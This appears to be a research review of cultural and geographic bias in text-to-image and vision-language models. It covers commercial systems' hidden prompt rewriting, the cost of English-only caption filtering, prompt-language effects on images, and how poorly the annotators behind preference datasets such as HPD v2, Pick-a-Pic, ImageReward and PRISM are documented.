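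### The hidden rewriting of prompts

Several commercial systems pass a user's prompt through a language model that expands, translates or otherwise edits it. Users usually cannot turn this step off, and the web versions do not show them the edited prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues studied the effects of this editing with a benchmark called WORLDVIEW in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026).

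The benchmark starts with 280 English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room". The researchers added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, so "a living room" became "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. They did this for 31 combinations of language and place, which brought the total to 8,960 prompts. They submitted the prompts to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 between January 2025 and April 2026, and collected the revised prompts.

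Revised prompts for the United States stayed closest to those that named no place. For many other places, the language models kept adding the same few words. They added pyramids and pharaonic decoration to prompts about Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi bands to prompts about Mexico. For Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" or "alpine", appeared in 77% to 96% of the revised prompts, whatever the topic. Switzerland and the Nordic countries are rich and much photographed, so a shortage of images probably doesn't explain why their prompts were the most repetitive.

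To find out whether the new wording changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image's revisions of them to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 [dev]. They used identical settings, so any consistent difference between the paired images had to come from the wording. The main test used English prompts and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model described each image, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions.

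With the original Australian prompts, no descriptions of FLUX.2's images mentioned a desert, compared with 14.3% for the revised prompts. The kurta, a long South Asian shirt, appeared in 7.8% of descriptions for the original Indian prompts and 16.7% for the revised ones. The revised British prompts produced more pubs and cobblestones. In a smaller test on Switzerland, the researchers separated the effect of rewriting from that of translation, and the rewriting still added lederhosen and fondue.

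India was a partial exception. The open models drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts, so some of the stereotyping came from the image models themselves.

These results make it risky to blame image datasets for a stereotype in a commercial system's output without first checking the revised prompt. If the language model adds a kangaroo to a request for an Australian office, better-balanced training images will not remove it. The experiment does not show whether the language model adds such details because of its own training data, which is mostly text, or because of its developers' instructions.

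The experiment also does not show how much of GPT-Image's stereotyping comes from prompt rewriting, because other models made the pictures. Across the three commercial systems, on average 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the image descriptions were already distinctive in the revised prompts. The rest, more than half, could have come from the image models' own training. Stable Diffusion v1.3 does not rewrite prompts, so rewriting cannot explain its old Indian cars.

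Turning the rewriting off would also have a drawback, because the original prompts for Australia and the United States produced images with few recognisable signs of either country. Some users would prefer images without kangaroos, but others name a country because they want the picture to look like it.

### Does adding more varied images help?

The gaps do show up in recognition, although most of the direct evidence is a few years old. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people across six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of everyday object, collecting 61,940 images at $1.08 each. Unlike most web collections, the dataset contains photos that people took in their own region for this purpose.

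The researchers trained one image classifier on 38,353 pictures from ImageNet and another on the same set with 29,820 of the pictures replaced by images from GeoDE. On new GeoDE images, the first classifier's accuracy was 62.7% for Africa and 69.9% for Europe, while the second's was 86.7% and 90.0%. The gap between the regions shrank from 7.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

The 20-point gain for Europe suggests that much of the improvement came from learning what this kind of commissioned photograph looks like. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore tested both classifiers on Dollar Street, which has a different style. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, although it fell for some objects, such as dustbins. When they added images from one region at a time, accuracy rose more for that region than for Europe, so where the new pictures were taken mattered as well as their style.

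Dollar Street has been useful for training as well as testing. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (2024) cites earlier work in which classifiers trained on it had more even accuracy across regions and incomes than those trained on ImageNet. By contrast, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that models with better scores on standard tests had a wider gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street. *DataComp* (2023) also found that, among models trained on its dataset, those with higher average accuracy had a larger gap for the worst-served group. A model fine-tuned on Dollar Street did better than any of them.

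Commissioning a billion pictures at GeoDE's price would cost more than a billion dollars, so developers could realistically use such images only to supplement web data. These experiments tested whether models could name common objects, which is easier than drawing the full variety of a country's kitchens or weddings. Extra pictures may not be enough for text-to-image models, since Stable Diffusion mostly drew old Indian cars even though it had varied pictures of them to learn from.

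## Does the language of captions, prompts and judgements matter?

Many dataset builders discard most of the captioned pictures they find because the captions are not in English. English accounted for 35% of the 100 billion image-text pairs that Wang and colleagues collected, and about 44% of the web collection that Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetaCLIP 2*. An English-only rule would remove more than half of either collection. Language also matters when users write prompts and annotators read them.

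### Other languages show other places

Basu and colleagues extended their caption audit to four more languages in Re-LAION. They translated the captions into English by machine and then searched them for places as before. The table gives each continent's share of the captions that specify a location, in per cent:

| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
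| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

South America's share is about 16 times as large in Spanish as in English. Latin America's share of the Spanish captions is probably larger still, since Mexico presumably accounts for some of the North American captions. Africa's share hardly rises in any of the four languages, but none of them is widely spoken there. The audit did not cover Arabic, French, Portuguese or Swahili, so it cannot show how much African or Brazilian data an English filter removes.

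Some languages have few captions even without an English filter. Basu and colleagues required at least 1,000 captions per subject, and Hindi met that requirement for only five of the 20 subjects. In Wang and colleagues' collection, Japanese made up 8.8% of the data, Hindi 0.27%, Swahili 0.05% and Telugu 0.04%. Removing the English filter therefore adds far more data from Japan than from Telugu-speaking India.

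Datasets can also become mostly English without an explicit language rule. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) estimated that English captions made up about a third of a raw web crawl. Yet these captions dominated the image-caption pairs that an automatic quality filter scored highest. A filter that works best in English will tend to give English captions higher scores.

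### What English-only training costs

The main experiment on this question is *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, May 2024). The researchers trained SigLIP models, which learn to match images with captions as CLIP does, on three versions of a Google web dataset. The first contained only the English pairs, the second contained pairs in all languages, and the third contained the same pairs as the second with every caption translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the researchers trained three models per version to check that the differences were not due to chance.

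The translated version is what makes the experiment informative. Models trained on it read only English, just like the models trained on English pairs. Any difference between those two groups must come from the pictures and from what people wrote about them, since both had the same language to learn. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
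|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Naming household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Naming common objects (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photo | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the right caption for a COCO image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English filter improved the model's scores on ImageNet and COCO, the only benchmarks many developers checked, but worsened its results on the other tests. English-only models mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. On Dollar Street, they recognised 62.4% of items from the richest homes and 29.9% of items from the poorest. Training on the translated global data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

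Without translation, the global data helped much less with naming things, probably because the tests used English names. The country test did not depend on English names, because it used only the part of the model that processes images, plus up to 25 labelled examples per country. On that test the untranslated data worked as well as the translated data, so much of the benefit came from the pictures themselves.

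Pouget and colleagues suggest training on global data first and finishing with a short period of English-only training. This restored ImageNet accuracy to the level of the English-only models, but landmark accuracy fell to between 44.3% and 45.9%, preserving only about 0.5 to 2 points of the 5.6-point gain from global data. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training worked better. With equal parts of each, landmark accuracy was 48.3% and ImageNet accuracy was 69.7%. However, mixing requires training a new model from scratch, which takes more than 12 times as much compute as a short round of fine-tuning.

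The data a model is trained on last thus has a large influence. Post-training a text-to-image model mainly on English prompts might similarly erase some of what it learned about other places, although Pouget and colleagues did not test text-to-image models.

### Did later experiments agree?

In a separate test published the same month, Nguyen and colleagues translated all the captions in a DataComp pool of 128 million image-caption pairs into English, filtered the pool for quality and trained CLIP models on the result. In the GeoDE region where each model did worst, accuracy was 70.9% with translated captions and 66.6% with English-only data. Translation raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, and by 5.5 points for Africa, compared with ordinary filtering, which had no language rule.

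Unlike in *No Filter*, the English-only model also did worse on ImageNet, scoring 28.3% compared with 32.9%. The small size of the pool may explain why the results differ. Filtering left only 16 million English pairs, compared with 25.6 million translated ones, and losing data does more harm when a model has so little.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether translating the captions helped on its own. When they kept the images that ordinary filtering had selected and replaced their captions with translations, accuracy fell slightly. The improvement depended on the different images that passed the filter once their captions were translated.

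In the largest later test, from July 2025, Chuang and colleagues trained models on captions in their original languages and selected the data separately for each language. Training on 13 billion worldwide image-caption pairs instead of 13 billion English ones raised landmark accuracy from 52.8% to 65.8% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 79.5%. They then increased the total to 29 billion pairs, which included as many English pairs as the English-only model was trained on. Landmark accuracy reached 69.0% and ImageNet accuracy 81.3%, both higher than with English alone. A smaller model trained in the same way still lost accuracy on ImageNet. The loss of English performance that Pouget and colleagues observed is therefore avoidable, at least with a large enough model and enough training.

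The benefit for landmarks has held up well, but the benefit for everyday objects is less certain. On Dollar Street, the model scored 37.2% after either 13-billion-pair training run, and only 37.9% after the longer one. One plausible reason is that people writing in any language name local landmarks, such as cathedrals, when they caption pictures of them, while few people post captioned pictures of household objects such as stoves.

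Developers can also give more weight to languages that are rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues raised seven of them, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, to 1% of the data each. For Maori, this meant showing the model the same captions about a thousand times as often. The model got better at matching images with captions in the seven languages and improved on tests of cultural diversity, but it did slightly worse in widely used languages.

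Translating non-English captions into English keeps the foreign pictures and most of what their captioners noticed, but translating English captions into other languages adds no new pictures or captioners. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) reports that captions written in a language differ in content from translated ones, and recommends collecting captions from native speakers where possible.

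### The language of the prompt

A user who asks a text-to-image model for "a German person" in Finnish gives it two conflicting cultural signals, the identity named in the prompt and the language the prompt is written in. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) used such conflicts in *SoS* ("surface over semantics") to test which signal has more influence. They combined 171 cultural identities with 14 languages, hired native speakers to translate the prompts, and generated images with seven models. The newest models, such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, date from 2024.

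Their score compares each image with two averages:

SoS = cos(m, e) − cos(s, e)

Here e is the image as a list of numbers, m is the average of all images for the same identity across all languages, and s is the average of all images from the same prompt language across all identities. The cosine measures how similar two lists are. If the picture of the German has a similarity of 0.70 to the average "German" image and 0.75 to the average image from a Finnish prompt, the score is −0.05, which means that the language influenced the picture more than the named identity did.

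Six of the seven models had negative average scores, the lowest being −0.048. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model that averaged 0.05, but even its images followed the prompt language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which it had not been trained to read. The other six showed what Holtermann and colleagues call a strong surface tendency in at least two languages. Here "strong" means the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations would count as strong even if the overall effect were tiny.

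A negative score can result from either a cultural stereotype or a model's failure to interpret the prompt, and the score does not distinguish between them. For Finnish prompts, the models often generated snowy forests, and Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of the pictures, which looks like a cultural association with the language. Kandinsky 3, a bilingual model, generated butterflies and dreamlike scenes for prompts in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and several other languages. It probably could not interpret the prompts, so its pictures resembled one another whichever identity the prompts named.

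In a small human check, three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds chose the best-fitting culture from five options for each of 450 images. They agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and the score matched their majority choice 74% of the time. They were better placed to recognise some of the 171 identities than others.

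### Looks and values

In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), Lyu, Yao and colleagues studied newer systems, including FLUX.2 [dev] and Google's Nano Banana 2. They wrote prompts describing situations that different cultures might handle differently, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. The teacher could lecture while students raise their hands, or lean in to listen to one of them. When a system keeps producing one version although the prompt allows others, they call this "visual value leakage".

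The researchers varied the prompt's language and setting separately. They described the same scene in English and in Chinese, with three versions in each language: one named no country, one asked for the scene to be set in China, and one asked for it to be set in the United States. Comparing English and Chinese prompts with the same setting isolates the effect of language, while comparing the two countries within one language isolates the effect of the stated place.

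AI models looked for evidence of two opposing values in each image, such as hierarchy and equality. The score was

S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

where each term is a number of images. If 20 images out of 100 showed only hierarchy, 70 only equality and 10 both, the score would be −0.5. If 15 images then switched from equality to hierarchy, it would rise to −0.2.

In Lyu and colleagues' test of six systems on 960 scenes, switching from English to Chinese changed no value's average score by more than 0.09. Changing the setting from the United States to China raised the score for hierarchy by 0.31 in English and 0.28 in Chinese, and lowered individualism by 0.22 and 0.18. Most systems still had the same overall leanings, preferring equality and enjoyment in both languages, although China scores much higher than the United States on hierarchy and much lower on indulgence in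 the national survey data used for comparison.

These findings need not contradict those of Holtermann and colleagues. A Chinese prompt could change the clothes and furniture in a picture while leaving the parents and children on equal terms. The newer systems probably handle other languages better, since the English and Chinese versions of the family scene that Lyu and colleagues show look much alike. Some of the systems also rewrite prompts before drawing, which may remove part of the effect of language. Lyu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which prompts in other languages tended to produce culturally neutral or English-dominated images, the opposite of the snowy Finnish forests.

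The human check on the value scores was also small, with nine people taking part and three of them reviewing each of 60 images. Their agreement was fair (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62), and the automatic method matched their majority with a kappa of 0.65. The scores also depend on where the evidence comes from. The systems appeared comfortable with uncertainty when the AI models listed possible signs of each value before seeing the images, but most appeared to avoid it when the models searched the images directly. The finding that country matters more than language is more reliable, because it is based on images of the same scenes scored by the same method.

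### Do preferences carry over between languages?

Much preference data exists only in English. Ban and colleagues removed prompts that weren't in fluent English, and the PRISM participants all spoke English. A developer who tunes a model on such data hopes the improvement will carry over to users who write in Thai or Amharic.

Whether preference tuning in English affects a text-to-image model's pictures for prompts in other languages depends largely on the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. If the encoder represents a Thai prompt much like its English translation, tuning in English should change the pictures for both, including any drift towards photorealism. If it cannot represent the meaning of Thai text, the tuning may make the pictures more attractive without making them fit the request. None of the studies in this section tuned an image model on preferences in one language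 and tested it in another. Holtermann and colleagues cite related work on how fine-tuning in several languages shifts a language model's cultural values and how its moral judgements vary between languages. That work covers only text, and not all fine-tuning is preference tuning.

A reward model might not rank the same two images the same way in every language. The closest evidence on images comes from *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), which tested 12 models that match images with text. The test uses pairs of captions or images that differ in one small detail. It covers English and 13 other languages, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. The amount of web text in a language was a better predictor of the models' performance than the language's similarity to English. When given captions in several languages, the models tended to prefer an English caption to the correct one in another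 language, even in languages they otherwise handled well.

This is a test of retrieval, but it matters for reward models because some of them start from the same kind of model, such as PickScore, which is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. A general bias toward English would not change which of two images such a model ranks higher for a Thai prompt, as long as it lowered both scores by the same amount.

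Poor understanding of the prompt could change how a reward model ranks images. Suppose, as a simplification, that an image's score is the sum of one part for looks and one for fit with the prompt. A plain picture of the right dish gets 0.5 for looks and 1.0 for fit, and a beautiful picture of the wrong dish gets 1.0 and 0.2. The right dish wins by 1.5 to 1.2. If the model gives only half as much credit for fit when the prompt is in Thai, the wrong dish wins by 1.1 to 1.0. Looks would then have the most influence in the languages the model understands worst. Researchers could check this by translating the prompts in an existing preference dataset and counting how often the predicted winner changes.

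The preference for English could matter more directly for vision-language models, because their reward models compare written answers. A reward model with this bias might score an English answer above an equally good answer in the user's own language.

### Where language and culture come apart

English captions and judgements also come from outside Britain, North America and Australia. One English caption in the audit by Basu and colleagues is about accidents on a road near Calabar, in Nigeria, and another advertises a house for rent in Ntinda, a suburb of Kampala. An English-only dataset keeps Nigerians, Ugandans and Indians who write online in English but excludes their neighbours who write in Hausa, Luganda or Telugu. The filter selects people within countries as well as between them, and in many places it probably favours those with more schooling and money.

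Adding languages does not always bring in the missing cultures. Pouget and colleagues tested their models on pictures that native speakers of five languages had chosen to represent their own concepts. Training on translated global data improved accuracy for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin pictures, but not noticeably for the Tamil and Swahili ones. On another set of 3,600 images with captions in 36 languages, the researchers found no significant difference between the English-only and global models with either English or translated captions. They concluded that tourists had probably taken most of that set's pictures of non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures for the Arab world, 12 showed cars, and an Arabic caption does not make such a picture more informative about Arab life.

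The same problem affects the choice of annotators, because a developer who recruits by language alone will not know where they live. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima can read the same prompt but may disagree about what a proper breakfast looks like, and an English speaker in Lagos may be a much better judge of a Nigerian wedding than an English speaker in Leeds.

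## Who supplies the judgements in preference datasets?

The papers that introduced three widely used preference datasets for text-to-image models describe the annotators but don't give their countries. The datasets are Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2), by Wu and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic, by Kirstain and colleagues, and the comparisons used to train the reward model *ImageReward*. All three date from 2023, and the image generators they compare are long out of date, but researchers still build on the datasets. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators that work in a few steps, lists Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 among its datasets.

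The table shows what the papers report where they describe their annotators:

| | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers | 6,394 users, of whom 4,375 supplied PickScore's training data | Not reported |
| Country | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Language | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Other background | Gender, age, education, employment | Not reported | 95.8% had at least a college-level education |
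| Recruitment | Contractors, after a ranking test | Volunteers from social media | Through an annotation company, after a test |
| Pay | 20 yuan an hour (25 for checkers) | None | "Legal market prices" |
| Rating rules | Short guidance that leaves room for personal taste | Pick a favourite or declare a tie | Long rulebook with scores and examples |
| Link from choice to person | None | Anonymous user ID | Known to the researchers |

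Wu and colleagues give the fullest description of their annotators. Of the 57, 32 were women, 37 were in the 25–35 age group and 50 had been to college or university. Wu and colleagues call them experts in one table but describe them in the text as average people without special training in art. They argue that these figures make HPD v2 more transparent than datasets gathered from anonymous web users. But they published only totals, so nobody can check whether men and women, or older and younger people, chose differently. They also acknowledge that when annotators disagree, it is usually hard to tell noise from a real difference in taste.

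In a small pool, each labeller has a lot of influence. For HPD v2's training data, each prompt had four images ranked by one labeller, and each ranking yielded six pairwise comparisons. The 107,515 rankings became 645,090 comparisons, or about 12,900 for each of the 50 labellers if they shared the work evenly. One labeller's unusual dislike of crowded compositions, for example, could affect 2% of the training data.

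PickScore's training data contains about 133 comparisons per user, but many of these comparisons use repeated prompts. Wu and colleagues calculated that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's records come from prompts that appear more than 50 times, although these make up only 4.7% of distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues gave repeated prompts less weight when they trained PickScore. The weighting applies to prompts rather than users, so a user who tried many different prompts still had more influence than one who tried a few.

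### Where the annotators probably live

Wu and colleagues, who worked mainly at universities and companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, paid annotators in yuan and warned them about errors in machine-translated prompts. The ImageReward team, from Beijing, supplied Chinese machine translations of the prompts and wrote a rulebook that refers to what people find acceptable in "the Chinese cultural environment". So most annotators for both datasets probably lived in China, or at least read Chinese.

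Almost all of Pick-a-Pic's users probably lived outside mainland China, which blocks the social media sites where Kirstain and colleagues recruited them. It also blocks Gmail and Discord, and users needed one of the two to sign in. There is no similar clue to how many users lived in other places, such as Lagos or Los Angeles.

The judgements may therefore come from very different places than the training images. China supplied only about 1% of the images in ImageNet and Open Images, but its residents probably supplied most of the choices in two of the best-known preference datasets. None of the three papers indicates that Africa or South America supplied a sizeable share.

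ImageReward's prompts came from DiffusionDB, as did many of HPD v2's. Under the rulebook, annotators who find unfamiliar words from Western culture or an unfamiliar artist's name in a prompt should consult the Chinese translation or search for images. They may leave a word unexplained if they think it does not affect the score. An annotator could therefore judge a prompt from another culture with the help of image search results.

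Testing a reward model trained on one dataset against choices from another gives a rough idea of how much the annotator pools differ. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the ImageReward model predicted 61.1% of choices correctly, well below PickScore's 70.5% and not far above random guessing. On ImageReward's test set, the ImageReward model did better, with 65.1% to PickScore's 62.9%. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that paid workers may have produced different data from volunteers, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the annotators because the datasets also differ in size, prompts and images, and the reward models have different designs.

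The pools' preferences also have a lot in common. PickScore, trained on volunteers' choices, predicted the choices of HPD v2's contractors 79.8% of the time, slightly more often than two individual contractors agreed with each other (78.1%). Many of those choices were easy, because the test set mixed strong and weak image generators. Contractors agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

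These datasets are also poorly suited to studying cultural disagreement, since few of their prompts concern the things that differ most between homes and countries. People from Chengdu and Chicago may well agree about which picture of a dragon is better but disagree about what a family dinner looks like. Of ImageReward's 8,878 prompts, 8,200 fall under people, arts, outdoor scenes, artefacts or animals. Food, indoor scenes and five other categories share the remaining 678.

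### Having a preference and applying a rulebook

Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts and knew what they wanted, so their choices between images expressed their own preferences. The ImageReward paper, by contrast, describes a procedure in which almost every step brought the annotators' judgements closer to the researchers' own.

Applicants studied the rulebook and took a test. The researchers measured how often each applicant agreed with them and with the other annotators, and did not hire those with low scores. Annotators then labelled each prompt, rated every image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, fit with the prompt and fidelity, and ranked the images. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's earlier scores. Inspectors checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to someone else. To test the finished reward model, the researchers used 466 prompts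 from annotators who had agreed with them more than the others had. The model's 65.1% accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts the choices of people who tended to agree with the researchers.

Some of the rules concern obvious faults, such as a unicorn with two horns, but others depend on local custom. For example, the rulebook counts a picture of someone eating noodles with their hands as an error, on the grounds that people use utensils. In Sri Lanka and southern India, many people eat string hoppers, a dish of steamed rice noodles, by hand. An annotator from Colombo who followed the rulebook would have to mark down an accurate picture of someone eating them.

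The rules on harm also combine standards from different places. In answer to a question about Chinese norms, they allow nudity in art if the prompt calls for it, but not in pictures of real people. They also forbid content that demeans people because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, age or disability, a list that closely resembles the categories in US anti-discrimination law. Under the rules, annotators should choose the less toxic image even if the other fits the prompt better, so their choice between two such images may reflect only the rule and not their own preferences.

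Even with the rulebook, annotators' choices still depended partly on personal taste. Two annotators chose the same image in only 65.3% of comparisons, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. The researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time. The rules probably settled the cases they mentioned, but annotators had to use their own judgement in much of the rest.

Wu and colleagues allowed for a wider range of tastes. They asked applicants to rank 300 groups of images, and checkers compared the results with their own rankings. Applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well, although the researchers decided which explanations were good enough. The team hired 61% of applicants.

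Even an instinctive choice may not express what the annotator wants, as a recent commercial example shows. In *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media on internal documents about the contractors, at least hundreds of them, who review image edits by Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They see real users' requests and uploaded photographs, and compare two edited versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, they judge whether an edit follows the user's request, whether it leaves the rest of the image alone, whether it has visible flaws and how good it is overall. The instructions also tell contractors to trust their intuition and, when in doubt, to go with their first impression.

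Many of the requests are sexual, and some ask Copilot to alter photographs of real women. The contractors' job is to judge the quality of the edits, not to flag requests they find offensive. One complained on an internal message board about having to work out which model had produced the "appropriate bust size". That contractor's choice between two edits shows which one looked better or carried out the request better, not that the contractor thought Copilot should have made either. The company that designed the task decides whether Copilot should make such edits, whatever the contractor's own values are.

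An annotator's location may be a poor guide to whose norms a dataset records. Cox notes that AI companies have used poorly paid workers overseas to train their models. Suppose a worker in Nairobi rates images by a rulebook written in California, and knows that too many disagreements with the checkers will end the contract. The dataset's country column would list the judgements as Kenyan, but the worker's own view would affect them only where the rulebook gave no guidance or the checkers were lenient.

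Where annotators live still affects what they know. No rulebook can list every dish and garment, and a Ghanaian annotator will notice a badly drawn plate of banku that someone unfamiliar with the dish would accept. Researchers could measure a rulebook's effect by asking the same people to judge the same images twice, once by the rules and once by their own taste. If annotators from different countries disagreed much more without the rules, that would show the rules had masked differences in taste.

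### Annotators are poorly documented elsewhere too

Some other kinds of dataset also lack information about their annotators. In the same study as their caption audit, Nayeem and Rafiei examined the documentation of 16 resources. Eleven were text benchmarks, such as collections of mathematics or medical questions, and the other five were the image-text datasets whose geography they had measured. None was a preference dataset, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference-tuning data.

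Two people scored each resource on six criteria. For each criterion, a resource got 0 if its documentation did not mention the subject, 1 if it did, and 2 if it also provided something that others could inspect, such as a data field. The annotator criterion included expertise, demographics, location, recruitment, pay and quality control. Nine of the 16 resources (56.2%) mentioned annotators, but none provided their attributes as usable data. The 56.2% may overstate how many described their annotators, since the criterion also counted statements that a resource had used no human annotators.

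The documentation was much better on where the content came from. All 16 resources got the full 2 points for this, usually by naming a source such as an examination, Wikipedia or Reddit. All 16 also mentioned the users or settings their results were meant to apply to, but none described these in a way that others could check. A developer can therefore find out that a set of questions came from a medical examination, but often not who decided the correct answers or which countries' clinics they suit.

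Nayeem and Rafiei recommend that dataset builders report annotators' expertise, location, recruitment and pay, along with the checks on their work. Totals like those in the HPD v2 paper are not enough to compare groups of annotators. For that, researchers need an annotator ID with each choice and a profile of each annotator.

### What linked profiles make possible

PRISM, a text dataset by Kirk and colleagues, links every rating by ID to a profile of the participant who gave it, including their background and stated values. In November and December 2023, its 1,500 participants filled in a survey and then talked to language models about subjects of their choice. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants received no rules on what makes an answer good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with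 21 models.

Kirk and colleagues used these links to rank the models separately for different groups. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than in the sample as a whole. A small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. These models are now obsolete, but the shifts show that a developer could have chosen a different model as the best by recruiting participants in a different region.

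The size of each shift is less certain. The UK and US samples had at least 300 people each, which left no more than 900 for the rest of the world. Some regions included only a few countries. Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 participants gave noisy rankings, in which the top ten models differed little. Some of the regional differences could therefore be due to chance.

The subject of the conversation also mattered. Zephyr, an open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations without a set theme, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues partly allowed for this by using participants who had held equal numbers of conversations on controversial subjects, on personal values and without a theme. People in different regions could still have asked different questions within those categories, but participants also disagreed when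 they asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants used almost the same words to ask whether God exists, and people in such groups still preferred different answers.

The researchers also compared PRISM with votes from Chatbot Arena (now the text version of Arena). OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. Chatbot Arena's users asked more often about coding and other practical tasks, so the difference reflects what people asked as well as who they were.

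Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each chose one model for a whole population, to see how the choice of participants affects everyone else. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative samples, and other panels of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers measured how well that model suited the whole population and the people the narrower panels left out.

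Small panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Panels drawn from one group also tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well. In the US sample, all-male panels chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. The population gave higher average ratings to the models chosen by all-white panels than to those chosen by representative panels, but the all-white panels' choices left non-white participants worse off.

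No panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others, compared with 25% if participants chose at random. Its chance could only be lower against all 20 other models at once.

Researchers can repeat part of the panel experiment with Pick-a-Pic, which includes user IDs, but not with HPD v2, whose choices aren't linked to the people who made them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reconstructs the choices of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons, trains a personal reward model for each user, and tests each model on 50 comparisons held back from training. This kind of analysis can show that two users have different tastes, but it cannot show whether people in Jakarta tend to choose differently from people in Oslo, because the IDs aren't linked to user profiles.

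## Do people in different places judge the same images differently?

Two people in the same city often disagree about a picture. If an annotator in Lagos and one in Rome make different choices on 40% of image pairs, we can't attribute the disagreement to location without knowing how often two annotators in Lagos differ. If they also differ 40% of the time, location makes no difference. A good test therefore needs several residents of each place to judge each image. Few studies of generated images do this. The answer also depends on the task, since people may agree that a picture shows a cooking pot but not that it looks African, attractive or offensive.

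### A test in three regions

Hall, Bell and colleagues collected more than 65,000 annotations of images from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia for *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024). The images showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were photographs from GeoDE, the commissioned collection of everyday objects. Two text-to-image models, both now long out of date, generated the others from prompts such as "car" or "car in Africa".

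After quality checks, the pool contained 20 annotators in Africa (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa), 17 in Europe (Great Britain, Italy, Romania and Spain) and 23 in Southeast Asia (Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand). All spoke fluent English and did the tasks in English. One annotator from each region judged each item.

In one task, annotators saw a reference image and two others. They marked which images showed the intended object, then chose which of the other two had an object more like the one in the reference and which they found more appealing. The researchers prepared 15,300 of these sets. In the other task, annotators looked at 6,600 single images and selected every geographic region where they thought similar objects, and then similar backgrounds, could be found.

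### What looks typical of a region

In-region annotators live in the region an image is meant to show, and out-of-region annotators live elsewhere. In-region annotators were more likely to recognise the object and background in real photographs as typical of the region. They were presumably right, since the photographs came from GeoDE, whose contributors had taken them there. The results for generated images were mixed.

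When the two groups disagreed about an image, Hall and colleagues found that in-region annotators often accepted things with few distinctive features, such as a plain bag or a car on an anonymous street. Out-of-region annotators more often accepted stereotypes, such as simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, meat and potatoes for Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa.

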